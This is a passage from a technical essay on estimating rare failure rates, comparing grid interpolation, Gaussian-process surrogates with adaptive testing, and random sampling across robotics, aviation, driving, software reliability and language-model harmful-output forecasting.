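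A weaker assumption limits only how steep the surface can be. The Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how fast a function can change per unit of distance, so the failure rates at two positions a distance d apart differ by at most Ld. The centre of a grid square of side h is h/√2 from each corner, so each corner rate is within Lh/√2 of the true rate at the centre. The average of the four corner rates, which is the bilinear estimate there, is also within Lh/√2 of the true rate. Lh/√2 is the largest error possible anywhere in the square.

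With h = 0.1 and L = 1, the limit is 7.1 percentage points. The bowl-shaped surface above has an L of 2.83, which gives a limit of 20 points, although the actual error never exceeds 1 point. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 point from the Lipschitz constant alone would require an L of at most 0.14, so the failure rate could change by no more than 14 points from one side of the table to the other. Both limits assume exact rates at the corners, so any sampling noise adds to them.

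### What a sharp step does

If the failure rate climbs from 0 to 100% over a short distance δ, L must be at least 1/δ, and the second derivative must reach at least 4/δ² somewhere. With h = 0.1, both limits exceed 100% once δ falls below about 0.07, so they rule nothing out. If the rate jumps at a single point, as it always does for a system that responds the same way every time and fails at some positions but not others, no finite L or M exists.

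Small variations in the test conditions can smooth out such steps in the failure rate. If objects land around their intended positions with a normally distributed error, the failure rate changes gradually as the intended position moves. But the positions have to vary widely to guarantee a small interpolation error. A standard deviation of 0.08, almost the full grid spacing, lowers the second-derivative limit on the interpolation error for a straight step to about 5 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the limit is 76 points.

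A step in the failure rate causes interpolation errors only in the grid squares it crosses. Suppose the arm always fails to the right of the line x = 0.39 and never to the left. The interpolated rate climbs from 0 to 100% between 0.3 and 0.4, so it is almost 90% just left of the line, where the arm never fails. The interpolated overall rate is 65%, compared with a true rate of 61%. For a straight step parallel to the grid, the error in the overall rate can't exceed half the grid spacing, or 5 percentage points. The map may therefore be good enough for estimating the overall rate even though it is badly wrong near the step.

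Kochenderfer and colleagues encountered a step of this kind in their 2010 study, which used the same grid to estimate the probability of a conflict between two aircraft. They found that the accuracy "can be quite poor" compared with other methods, and attributed this to the coarse grid. They defined a conflict as an altitude difference of less than 100 feet at the closest approach, and their grid had a point every 100 feet, so only the point at zero lay inside the conflict band. Linear interpolation at closest approach would give aircraft 50 feet apart a 50% chance of conflict, when a conflict is certain. Finer grids improved the estimates but needed many more points.

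Neural networks that approximate the drone version's table have similar trouble near boundaries. Boniol and colleagues compared five of them with the original table. The networks gave the right advice in 92% to 99% of the states where no manoeuvre was needed, but in only 57% to 70% of those that required one. The states that require a manoeuvre form narrower regions with more complex boundaries, where a small change in the state can change the correct advice.

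### Peaks between the test points

An interpolated rate is a weighted average of the rates at the corners of its square, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The highest rate on the map is therefore always at a test point, and interpolation adds nothing to an estimate of the worst-case failure probability. In the example with the small disc of glare, all four surrounding corners have a rate of zero, so the interpolated rate is zero throughout a square where the arm fails at 79% of positions. Interpolating in log-odds has the same limitation, because those estimates also stay between the lowest and highest corner rates.

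A known Lipschitz constant L would limit how high a hidden peak could be. With L = 1 and four corners at zero, the failure rate inside the square can't exceed 7.1%. But the evaluator has to justify the value of L from knowledge of the system. Differences between the true rates at neighbouring test points give only a lower bound on L, and the 605 successes around the disc of glare are consistent with an L of zero.

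The formula also gives no margin of error for its estimates between test points. In the 2010 comparison, the interpolated conflict probabilities had a standard error of zero because they involved no random sampling, but they could be less accurate than estimates from simulated flights, which had nonzero standard errors. Two grid squares with the same corner rates get identical estimates, even if rates change gradually around one square and jump from one test point to the next around the other.

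## The case for fitting a smooth surface and choosing tests adaptively

Bilinear interpolation uses only the four nearest test points and gives no margin of error. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have correlated values, uses every test result, accepts test points in any arrangement, and gives a standard deviation for each estimate. Evaluators use it as a surrogate model, a statistical model that is fast to run and predicts outcomes at untested points. They then spend their remaining trials where its predictions are weakest, because those trials are the most informative. Smoothing has its best chance of replacing exhaustive testing here, where there are only a few physical conditions to vary and trials are slow or expensive.

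### From test results to a surface

The evaluator first chooses a kernel, a formula k(x, x′) for the covariance between the values at two inputs. Liao and colleagues used a common one for their robot arm:

k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²/ℓᵢ²).

The sum runs over the coordinates, τ is the standard deviation of the value at any input before testing, and ℓᵢ is the length scale for coordinate i, the distance over which outcomes stay similar. The values at two inputs one length scale apart have a correlation of 37%, which falls to 2% at two length scales. Separate length scales let the surface change quickly with one coordinate, for example the object's position, and slowly with another, such as the height of the table.

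The model treats the values at all inputs, tested and untested, as jointly normal. Suppose n tests gave the results y, each with noise variance σ². Conditioning on those results gives a mean and a variance at any input x:

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the covariances between x and the test points, and C is the matrix of covariances among the test points, with σ² added along its diagonal. Both formulas assume an average value of zero before testing. With a single noise-free test at a point that has correlation ρ with x, the mean at x is ρ times the result, and the variance falls from τ² to τ²(1 − ρ²). With several tests, C⁻¹ corrects for overlap, so two noise-free tests at neighboring points count for little more than one.

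In the grid square where the arm succeeds at three corners and fails at the fourth, bilinear interpolation gives a failure rate of 25% at the centre. A Gaussian process fitted to the same four results, with failures scored as 1, successes as 0 and the results treated as exact, gives 28% with a length scale of 0.2 (twice the grid spacing) and 13% with a length scale of 0.05. The standard deviation at the centre is 12% of τ with the longer length scale. With the shorter one it is 96% of τ, because the corners then provide almost no information about the centre.

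### What the standard deviation depends on

If the noise is Gaussian and the kernel settings stay fixed, the results y affect the mean at a point but not the variance, which depends only on where the tests lie. The standard deviation at the centre of that grid square would be the same if all four corners had succeeded. A person who saw one failure among dozens of successes would probably become less sure about the surrounding area, but the model's uncertainty there doesn't grow.

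In practice, evaluators usually re-estimate the kernel settings as results arrive, which lets the results affect the uncertainty indirectly. They pick the settings that maximise

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ C⁻¹ y − ½ log det C − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term penalises settings that make the results surprising. The second penalises settings that allow a wide range of surfaces, because the determinant of C grows as the test points become less correlated. A failure close to several successes usually shortens the fitted length scale, which raises the uncertainty between test points over the whole table, even far from the failure.

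The opposite happens when nothing fails. Every result is then 0, so the first term vanishes and the second favours a small τ and long length scales. After the 605 successes around the disc of glare, the fitted surface would be flat at zero with a tiny standard deviation, even inside the disc. Partial pooling had the same weakness. An evaluator can prevent this false certainty by setting an upper limit on the length scale, but the uncertainty inside the disc then depends on that limit, which didn't come from the trials.

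### Pass or fail results

The values of a Gaussian process can be any number, while a failure probability has to lie between 0 and 1. With a length scale of 0.2, four failing corners would put the failure rate at the centre at 112%. The usual remedy is to let the Gaussian process describe the log-odds of failure, f(x), and to convert them with the logistic function:

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))).

Moss and colleagues took a shortcut for their runway detector. They replaced each test result of 0 or 1 with a number slightly inside that range, converted it to log-odds, and applied the ordinary formulas with fixed kernel settings. So the uncertainty on the log-odds scale still depended only on where the tests were.

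Gaussian process classification instead treats each result as a random pass or fail, with probability p(x) of failure at input x. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, used it to find the conditions in which an automated car runs into the back of a traffic jam. To estimate the failure probability at a new input, the method finds the distribution of the log-odds of failure there, given all the results, and then averages the logistic function over that distribution. This calculation has no exact formula, so Batsch and colleagues used a normal approximation.

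The averaging can change the predicted failure probability considerably. If the log-odds at some position have a mean of −3, the prediction is 5% when their standard deviation is 0 and 13% when it is 2. Poorly tested positions therefore get a higher predicted failure rate than well-tested ones with the same central estimate. In this version, test results also affect the uncertainty directly, because a trial gives the most information about the log-odds where failure and success are about equally likely.

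### Choosing the next test

The simplest rule is to run the next test where the standard deviation is largest. Another is to run the test that would most reduce the total variance over all candidate inputs. The evaluator can calculate this reduction before running the test, because the variance formula doesn't involve the result. With fixed settings, the evaluator could use either rule to list every test before the first trial. Testing becomes adaptive only when the evaluator refits the kernel or uses a rule that depends on the predicted values.

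Even the simplest rule can be a better use of trials than repetition. Suppose the evaluator runs the arm once at each of the 121 grid points and then follows this rule with a short, fixed length scale. The next tests would be at the centres of the grid squares, because those positions are farthest from any test. About a hundred more trials would cover all the centres, including the centre of the disc of glare, and reveal the failure after a total of 221 trials instead of 605. A disc with a radius slightly under 0.05 could still fit between those 221 points.

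Liao and colleagues had the most success with a rule called Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The rule compares many surfaces that fit the results so far and picks the input where individual surfaces make confident but conflicting predictions. It avoids inputs where every surface predicts even odds, because another trial there would reveal little about which surface is right.

### A robot arm tested in every configuration

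Liao and colleagues had exhaustive results from a real arm, so they could check how much testing an adaptive method saves. They fine-tuned a general-purpose robot-control model for three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. The 2,331 configurations combined three table heights, three camera viewpoints and the 86 to 93 grid positions the arm could reach, depending on the height. The first two tasks had 804 configurations each, and the pot task had 723 because its objects couldn't overlap. The researchers ran each configuration once, at about a minute per trial, and scored progress from 0 for complete failure to 2, 3 or 6 for full success, depending on the task.

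They then replayed the testing on a computer, revealing the stored results one at a time. Each replay began with 30 random configurations and ended at 100, about an eighth of the total for a task. In some replays they picked the other 70 at random, and in others they used a search rule. They could compare the surrogate's predictions for all the configurations with the full record.

Adaptive testing typically matched the best root-mean-square error of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. On a measure that also rewards realistic uncertainty, it typically saved 50 to 65 trials. Results also varied less between adaptive replays, which is useful to an evaluator who can test only once. The best surrogate was a set of four small neural networks, although a Gaussian process had competitive average error. Random testing also used a Gaussian process, so these savings measure the benefit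 of choosing tests well, not the advantage of a fitted surface over a plain average of random trials.

The arm's training examples came from two opposite quadrants of the table, two of the heights and two of the viewpoints. After 100 trials, the surrogates also accurately predicted its average performance in the other quadrants, at the remaining height and from the remaining viewpoint. One probable reason is that the effect of changing several conditions at once was roughly the sum of the effects of changing each one, which makes a surface much easier to fit.

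In a smaller experiment on the cup task, Liao and colleagues used the surrogate to pick configurations where it predicted failure with high confidence, whether or not they had been tested in the replay. These configurations scored an average of 0.23 out of 3 in the full record, compared with 0.50 for the failures found in the replay. So the surrogate could identify weak spots, at least where performance was already poor.

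For every method, the error levelled off above zero. Liao and colleagues suggest that the surrogates were imperfect and trained on little data, and that the arm's behaviour or the grading may have been partly random. Yet they treated repeat trials as unnecessary because the arm had behaved consistently when they repeated some configurations. If its behaviour did vary, part of the "true" record is noise that no surrogate could predict. With one trial per configuration, they can't tell whether the remaining error comes from that noise or from a surrogate that smooths away real differences.

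This work builds on *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, in which Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) chose which tasks to test and on which robot-control models. Their search rule favoured tests that didn't require rearranging the scene. Tasks have no natural coordinates, so the researchers turned each written instruction into a list of numbers and treated tasks with similar numbers as neighbours. Standard language representations put too much weight on nouns, which placed different actions on the same object close together, so the researchers gave the verb a weight of 0.8 and the whole instruction 0.2. The surface is smooth only if choices like this weighting put tasks with similar failure rates near each other.

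### Estimating a failure rate for a runway detector

Moss and colleagues wanted the overall failure rate of their runway detector from as few simulator runs as possible. Each round of their method, Bayesian safety validation, runs three tests, one for each of three search rules:

- Exploration picks the input where the surface is most uncertain.
- Boundary refinement picks an input where the predicted failure probability is close to 50%.
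- Failure sampling draws an input from the region predicted to fail, in proportion to how often each input occurs in use.

Exploration and boundary refinement favour common inputs in the early rounds and gradually lose that preference.

After 333 rounds, or 999 runs, the detector had failed 571 times. The same number of random draws from the deployment distribution would have produced about six failures. Because the rules favored tests likely to fail, Moss and colleagues estimated the failure rate from the fitted surface rather than from the raw count. They evaluated the surface on a 500-by-500 grid, counted a failure wherever the predicted probability of failure was at least 50%, and weighted each point by how often it occurs in use. This gave a failure rate of 0.0058, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 runs. With 999 random draws, the standard error at that rate would be 0.0024,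 about 40% of the rate.

Nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from artificial problems with known answers. On three such problems, each with two inputs, the relative error after 999 runs was between 0.1% and 0.7%. The same Gaussian process, fitted to tests chosen without using earlier results, had errors of 17% to 58% on two of the problems. On the third, an ordinary grid came within 0.3%, so choosing tests adaptively could improve the estimate only slightly.

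Moss and colleagues also tried the rules separately and in combination, on a problem with two disconnected failure regions and a budget of 90 tests. Boundary refinement alone had a relative error of 94%, because it tends to keep testing around the first failure region it finds. Failure sampling alone had an error of 22%, exploration alone 4.4%, and all three together 3.6%. These are averages over only five repetitions, so the small advantage over exploration alone could be chance. Adding only boundary refinement to exploration raised the error to 18%, so exploration seems to account for most of the accuracy. Using all three rules produced failures in 30% of tests, compared with 4% for exploration alone, and the most likely failure found was about eight times as likely to occur in use.

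By 2023 the method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The two coordinates leave out weather, time of day and differences between runways, all of which Moss and colleagues name as inputs the method could later include.

### Predicting unseen driving scenarios

Developers of automated cars describe a traffic situation with a few numbers, simulate some of the combinations, and use a surrogate model to predict the rest. Batsch and colleagues simulated a car approaching a traffic jam, varying the car's speed, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam, and the angle covered by the car's radar. In one simulation, the car approached at 47.3 km/h with a radar angle of 11.4 degrees and hit the last vehicle, which was moving at 15.8 km/h. In another, with nearly the same speeds and an angle of 13.3 degrees, it avoided the collision.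 Their surrogate, a Gaussian process, placed the boundary between collision and no collision between these two points. To check the boundary's stability, they fitted the surrogate to two sets of 90 runs, chosen by different methods. The two boundaries differed by up to 4.5 (in a mixture of km/h and degrees), and with 900 runs in each set the largest gap fell to 1.25.

In *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios*, Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test, comparing four types of surrogate on emergency braking, following another car, lane keeping and parking, with between 5 and 20 inputs. They trained the surrogates on up to 10,000 simulations and checked the predictions against separate simulations. In the parking scenario, with evenly spread training runs, all four types captured the general behaviour but poorly predicted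 the serious crashes, which occurred in only about ten of the 10,000 training runs.

The Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates were also of little use for identifying its worst errors, because they were nearly the same everywhere. Winkelmann and colleagues attribute this to the usual kernels, in which uncertainty depends mainly on the distance to the nearest tests. When another car cuts in, it matters little whether the gap is 8 or 10 seconds, but it can matter a lot whether it is 1 or 3 seconds. The kernel gives both pairs the same correlation because each pair is two seconds apart. A neural network that could learn different levels of uncertainty for different inputs did better in three of the four scenarios. In lane keeping, however, rare episodes of unstable steering were modeled as noise, and the network's average predictions were poor.

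### Sudden jumps

Jumps in the results also cause problems. In *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions*, Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford (2022) modelled a car waiting to pull out at a T-junction. Their safety score was the closest distance between this car and an approaching one, minus a minimum safe distance. The score is undefined if the car doesn't pull out. Filling the gap with a constant created a jump in the surface. The fitted length scale became extremely short to accommodate it, and the predicted variance then grew large.

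This undermined the stopping rule, which was to continue testing until the surrogate was unlikely to misclassify any candidate input. At the T-junction, the surrogate hadn't met this condition after 150 rounds, even though its estimated failure rate of 3.7% was close to the true 3.8%. On a simple test function with a similar gap, testing stopped far too early, and the estimated failure rate was 1.9%, about half the true 3.7%.

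Sadeghi and colleagues solved the problem by fitting one model to predict whether a run has a score and another to predict the score when it exists. With both models, the estimates were 3.6% for the test function and 3.8% for the T-junction, where testing stopped after 81 runs on average. Fitting two models was possible because the evaluator can see which runs have no score. An evaluator who has never seen the arm fail in the glare has no such label for telling the two kinds of behaviour apart.

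### Aiming tests at rare failures

We can learn little about rare failures from the savings in average error that Liao and colleagues measured. Suppose one map of the table misses the disc of glare, where the arm is certain to fail, and is exactly right everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error is 8.9 percentage points, because the disc covers only 0.8% of the table. A second map shows the disc correctly but is 10 points too high everywhere else, and its error is 10.0 points. By this measure, the map that misses the disc is better. The failures in Liao and colleagues' study also weren't rare. On the cup task, with the table at its lowest, the arm averaged less than 0.7 out of 3 in one quadrant where it had no training examples.

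Defenders of surrogate models reply that evaluators can direct the tests at the predicted boundary between passing and failing. Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for ten driving scenarios with five parameters each. Their surrogate predicts how close the car comes to another vehicle, and anything under γ = 1 metre counts as a failure. The next test is the input with the highest value of

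β√v(x) − |m(x) − γ|.

The first part favours inputs with high uncertainty, and β, set at 0.5, controls how much uncertainty counts. The second part steers testing away from inputs where the predicted distance is far from the pass mark, since a more precise prediction there wouldn't change the verdict.

After 1,000 simulations, Tu and colleagues sorted the inputs into passes, failures and those too uncertain to classify. They correctly identified 59% of the failure region, compared with 25% for a grid that used four values of each parameter. Of the inputs they predicted would pass, 6% failed, compared with 19% for the grid. Two features of the study favour smooth methods. They estimated the true outcomes by interpolating linearly between the points of a finer grid, which left out any failure region small enough to fit between those points. They also acknowledge that the method needs a safety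 score that varies smoothly enough for the kernel. Even under these favourable conditions, the method failed to identify 41% of the failure region.

Winkelmann and colleagues tested the reply more directly by comparing evenly spread runs with runs aimed at the boundary. On the critical cases, the worst surrogate fitted to aimed runs often beat the best one fitted to evenly spread runs. For three of the four surrogates, the inputs flagged to catch 90% of the critical cases were critical at least about a hundred times as often as randomly picked inputs. The last 10% were much harder to find, and in some scenarios an evaluator who wanted to catch every critical case would have done no better than testing at random. Winkelmann and colleagues conclude that surrogates are well suited to deciding what to test first, but that people should treat the risks surrogates predict with caution.

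The best numerical support for this reply comes from *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Booth and Renganathan, 2025). Booth and Renganathan estimated failure rates between about 1 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000 on four mathematical test functions, using 150 to 600 runs. Random sampling would need about ten million runs for the lowest of these rates, according to Kim and colleagues' calculation.

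They begin by searching for the failure boundary, and found that this search soon stops paying off. In an example with a budget of 150 runs, the estimate was as good after 100 as at the end. They therefore stop once two successive updates have changed the estimated failure rate by less than ordinary sampling error. They then draw millions of inputs from the deployment distribution, predict each outcome with the surrogate, and spend the remaining runs on the inputs whose outcome is most in doubt. If the predicted failure probability is p, they measure the doubt by

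H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 50%. The final estimate uses the true outcomes for those inputs and the surrogate's predictions for the others. It was more accurate than continued boundary search on three of the functions and about equal on the simplest one. They also applied the method to a simulated aircraft wing with seven inputs, where a single run takes almost half an hour. Two separate attempts with 500 runs each put the failure rate at 0.000337 and 0.000343. The true rate is unknown, and the agreement shows only that the result is repeatable.

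The method depends on finding some failures early. Booth and Renganathan require at least 10 before the boundary search can end, and they required 40 for the wing. When they trained the surrogate only on draws from the deployment distribution, they couldn't get reasonable results, because almost all the draws landed where nothing fails. They also assume that the same input always gives the same output, and they say that a system that sometimes passes and sometimes fails would need new rules for deciding which tests to repeat.

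In these driving and wing simulations, each run also returns a margin, such as the distance to another car or the ratio of lift to drag. A margin can shrink steadily as conditions approach failure, so the surrogate can predict the failure boundary before any run has failed. The evaluator of the robot arm could similarly record how far off-centre the gripper closes. If that error rose from half a centimetre to one and a half towards one side of the table, the evaluator would know to test there next.

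A bare pass or fail gives no such warning. After 605 successes and no failures, the surrogate predicts no failure boundary near which to test, so the evaluator has to rely on exploration. Recording the gripper's error wouldn't help find the disc of glare either if the lamp disturbs the arm only inside the disc, because the margins at the surrounding test points would all look normal.

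## The case for random sampling without a smoothness assumption

If the evaluator had drawn the 605 table positions at random instead of placing them on a grid, the trials would very probably have revealed the disc of glare. About five positions would have landed inside it, and the chance of all 605 missing it is 0.8%. That chance depends only on the total area of glare, so the chance of seeing no failures would be the same if the lamp instead cast a thousand tiny specks with the same total area, even though no map based on 605 trials could show them all.

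The same reasoning works for any failure-probability surface, however jagged. A randomly drawn test fails with probability R, the overall failure rate, so each test is like a toss of the same biased coin. The number of input dimensions doesn't affect the calculation either. Free-text prompts are as easy to sample as positions on a table, provided the evaluator can draw from real prompts.

### The zero-failure bound

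If an evaluator draws n inputs independently, the chance that the system passes every test is (1 − R)^n. Suppose it does pass them all. The evaluator can then reject any failure rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate left satisfies

(1 − R)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n log(1 − R) = −3.00. For small R, log(1 − R) is almost exactly −R, so

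R ≈ 3/n.

After n straight successes, an evaluator can report a failure rate below 3/n with at most a 5% risk of passing a system whose true rate is higher. For 605 successes, this bound is 0.5%. The upper end of the Wilson interval for the same result is 0.63%, mainly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% risk of error at that end.

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 47,400, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000. The evaluator has to choose one of these plans before testing, because extending the test whenever it goes badly gives a poor system extra chances to pass. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests, and so of being rejected if no failures are allowed.

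If developers repair the system after a failure, the count goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. The evaluator also needs a fresh sample, since developers may have tuned the repaired system to the old sample.

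### Failure rates too low to test

For a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still means 100,000 failures a day. Aviation software also needs very low failure rates, which can take too long to verify by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. To show with 95% confidence that the program meets the limit, they would have to test for three times as long without a failure.

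The requirement of one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. According to Littlewood and Strigini, at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One extrapolates from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

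The other shortcut is to run several separately written versions of a program and let them vote. If three versions each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments on moderately reliable programs can refute a model of failures but can't confirm that the model holds for extremely rare failures.

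Their calculation gives shorter testing times for systems that receive few inputs. If a program gets one input a month and engineers can test ten a second, the expected wait for a failure during testing drops to 16 days. A chatbot's developer can also run tests in parallel, so the limit is how many queries the developer can afford to run and grade, rather than how many hours are available.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what an observer should believe after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it will survive a further time t is

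t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours without failure therefore gives even odds of another thousand. The formula also works approximately for counts of queries. After 30,000 random queries without a failure, the chance that the next million will also have none is about 3%.

An observer with strong prior grounds for trusting the program can be more confident, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could supply such grounds. Even if a development method had produced eight ultra-reliable programs in eight attempts, an observer with no other information should give the ninth only a 90% chance of being ultra-reliable. They also rejected the assumption behind interpolation, writing that "continuity assumptions cannot be used in validating software". Engineers can overload a bridge and infer that it will carry lighter traffic, but a program may fail on one particular combination of ordinary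 events. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about conventional programs, so whether this applies to trained neural networks has to be measured.

Regulators have kept statistical testing despite these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. The standard also notes how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

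### Dividing the inputs into classes

Testers have long tried to learn more from each test by dividing the inputs into classes that a program should treat alike and running a few tests in each, a method called partition testing. A grid relies on much the same idea, because it takes a success at one test point as evidence about the positions around it. *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) proposes the ideal version, a "revealing" class in which the program either fails on every input or succeeds on every input, so that one test is enough to judge the whole class.

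Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, argued that testers can't generally obtain uniform classes, in which the program is either right on every input or wrong on every input. In their example, a program sorts triangles into types. A tester could make every class uniform by grouping triangles by both the correct answer and the program's answer. But the tester would then have to know whether any triangles fall in the class "isosceles, but the program answers equilateral". Knowing that all such mismatched classes are empty amounts to a proof that the program is correct, which would make testing unnecessary. If the classes aren't uniform, one success is weak evidence about the rest of its class.

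Hamlet and Taylor also distinguished between testing to find failures and testing to gain confidence. Strange inputs help find failures, but only tests that mimic ordinary use can show how often the program will fail in ordinary use. They still thought partition testing worked well when testers built narrow classes around faults they expected, and they called it the only way to attack catastrophic failures too rare to appear in normal operation.

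*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defends partition testing and argues that some earlier findings against it were incorrect.

There is a way to use classes without trusting them. The tester draws inputs at random within each class and gives the class a share of the tests equal to its share of real use. If class i has share wᵢ and failure rate θᵢ, the chance that all n tests succeed is

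∏ (1 − θᵢ)^(n wᵢ).

Because the logarithm curves downward, this product is never larger than (1 − R)^n. The zero-failure bound therefore holds however badly the tester chose the classes, and good classes make the test more sensitive. If the evaluator runs the robot arm at six random positions in each of the 100 grid squares, the chance of missing the disc of glare is about 0.01%, compared with 0.9% for 600 positions drawn at random from the whole table.

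### Scenarios against miles

The same disagreement has returned in the testing of self-driving cars. Demonstrating safety by driving takes millions or billions of miles, so developers prefer to stage or simulate situations they expect to be difficult. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compare the two approaches by treating road miles as a sequence of scenarios drawn at random from the deployment distribution. Their measure of safety is the probability of failure per random scenario, θ. This is the overall failure rate R for a car that always responds the same way to the same scenario. The probability of a particular sequence of t random scenarios with k failures is

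θ^k (1 − θ)^(t − k),

and setting k to zero gives the starting point of the zero-failure bound.

Developers often stop testing once they have covered a chosen list of scenario types. Zhao and colleagues object that even complete coverage doesn't give a failure rate. To calculate one, a developer must also know how often each type occurs on the road.

They then ask which approach leaves a car safer after repairs. In their model, one fault causes failures in a fraction q of random scenarios, and engineers remove it completely if any test reveals it. After t random tests, the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)^t. If engineers instead run tᵢ tests of scenario type i, and each has a probability dᵢ of revealing the fault, the expected rate is

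q ∏ (1 − dᵢ)^(tᵢ).

Suppose engineers can run 1,000 tests, there are 50 scenario types, and a fault makes the car fail in 0.05% of real driving situations. If they draw all 1,000 tests at random from real driving, they miss the fault 61% of the time. If they instead draw 20 tests at random from each type, the chance of missing the fault depends on where it occurs. If it occurs only in a type that makes up 0.2% of driving, the car fails in a quarter of the situations of that type, and the tests miss the fault 0.3% of the time. If it occurs only in a type that makes up 20% of driving, the car fails in one in 400 situations of that type, and the tests miss the fault 95% of the time.

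Testing by scenario type does better than random testing here only when the type containing the fault makes up less than about 2% of driving. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. Engineers rarely know beforehand which type contains the fault, so they can't easily tell which method will do better. Random testing is the more natural choice when the goal is to measure how safe a finished car is rather than to find faults to repair.

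### Extrapolating the upper tail

The main objection to random sampling is that it takes many tests when failures are rare, and researchers have tried two ways of reducing that number for language models. In one, Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each query in a small random sample produces harmful output, then extrapolate to the highest probability in a much larger sample. These probabilities give the evaluator information that a record of successes alone lacks.

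They convert each query's probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. They then set S to 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries.

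Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the top 1% each have a harmful-output probability p of at least 1 in 100,000, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 1,000. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% multiplies log p by 0.6. If each further tenfold step does the same, the predicted probability is about 1.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 8% for the worst in 100,000.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For four versions of Claude, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases,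 compared with 72% for the simpler method.

About 72% of the tail forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability of producing the keyword were wrong by an average of 17 percentage points. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%.

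The method doesn't use the distance between queries, so two queries with almost the same wording can have completely different probabilities. It relies on regularity in the tail rather than smoothness across inputs. The highest probabilities in a large sample must fall on the line fitted to the highest ones in a small sample.

That assumption can fail in much the same way as smoothness. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that always makes the model answer harmfully, while the other queries follow the line. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, so the phrase would usually have no effect on the fitted line, but a deployment of 90,000 has an 83% chance of including it at least once. Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation also applies. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled,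 and success over that range doesn't establish that the line continues to a billion queries.

### Estimating rare failures one query at a time

Angell and colleagues aim to measure p(x) at a single query with fewer answers. If a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator sampling directly from it would need tens of thousands of answers to estimate that rate. They instead apply importance sampling to the model's answers, rather than its inputs, by drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that is more likely to comply. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

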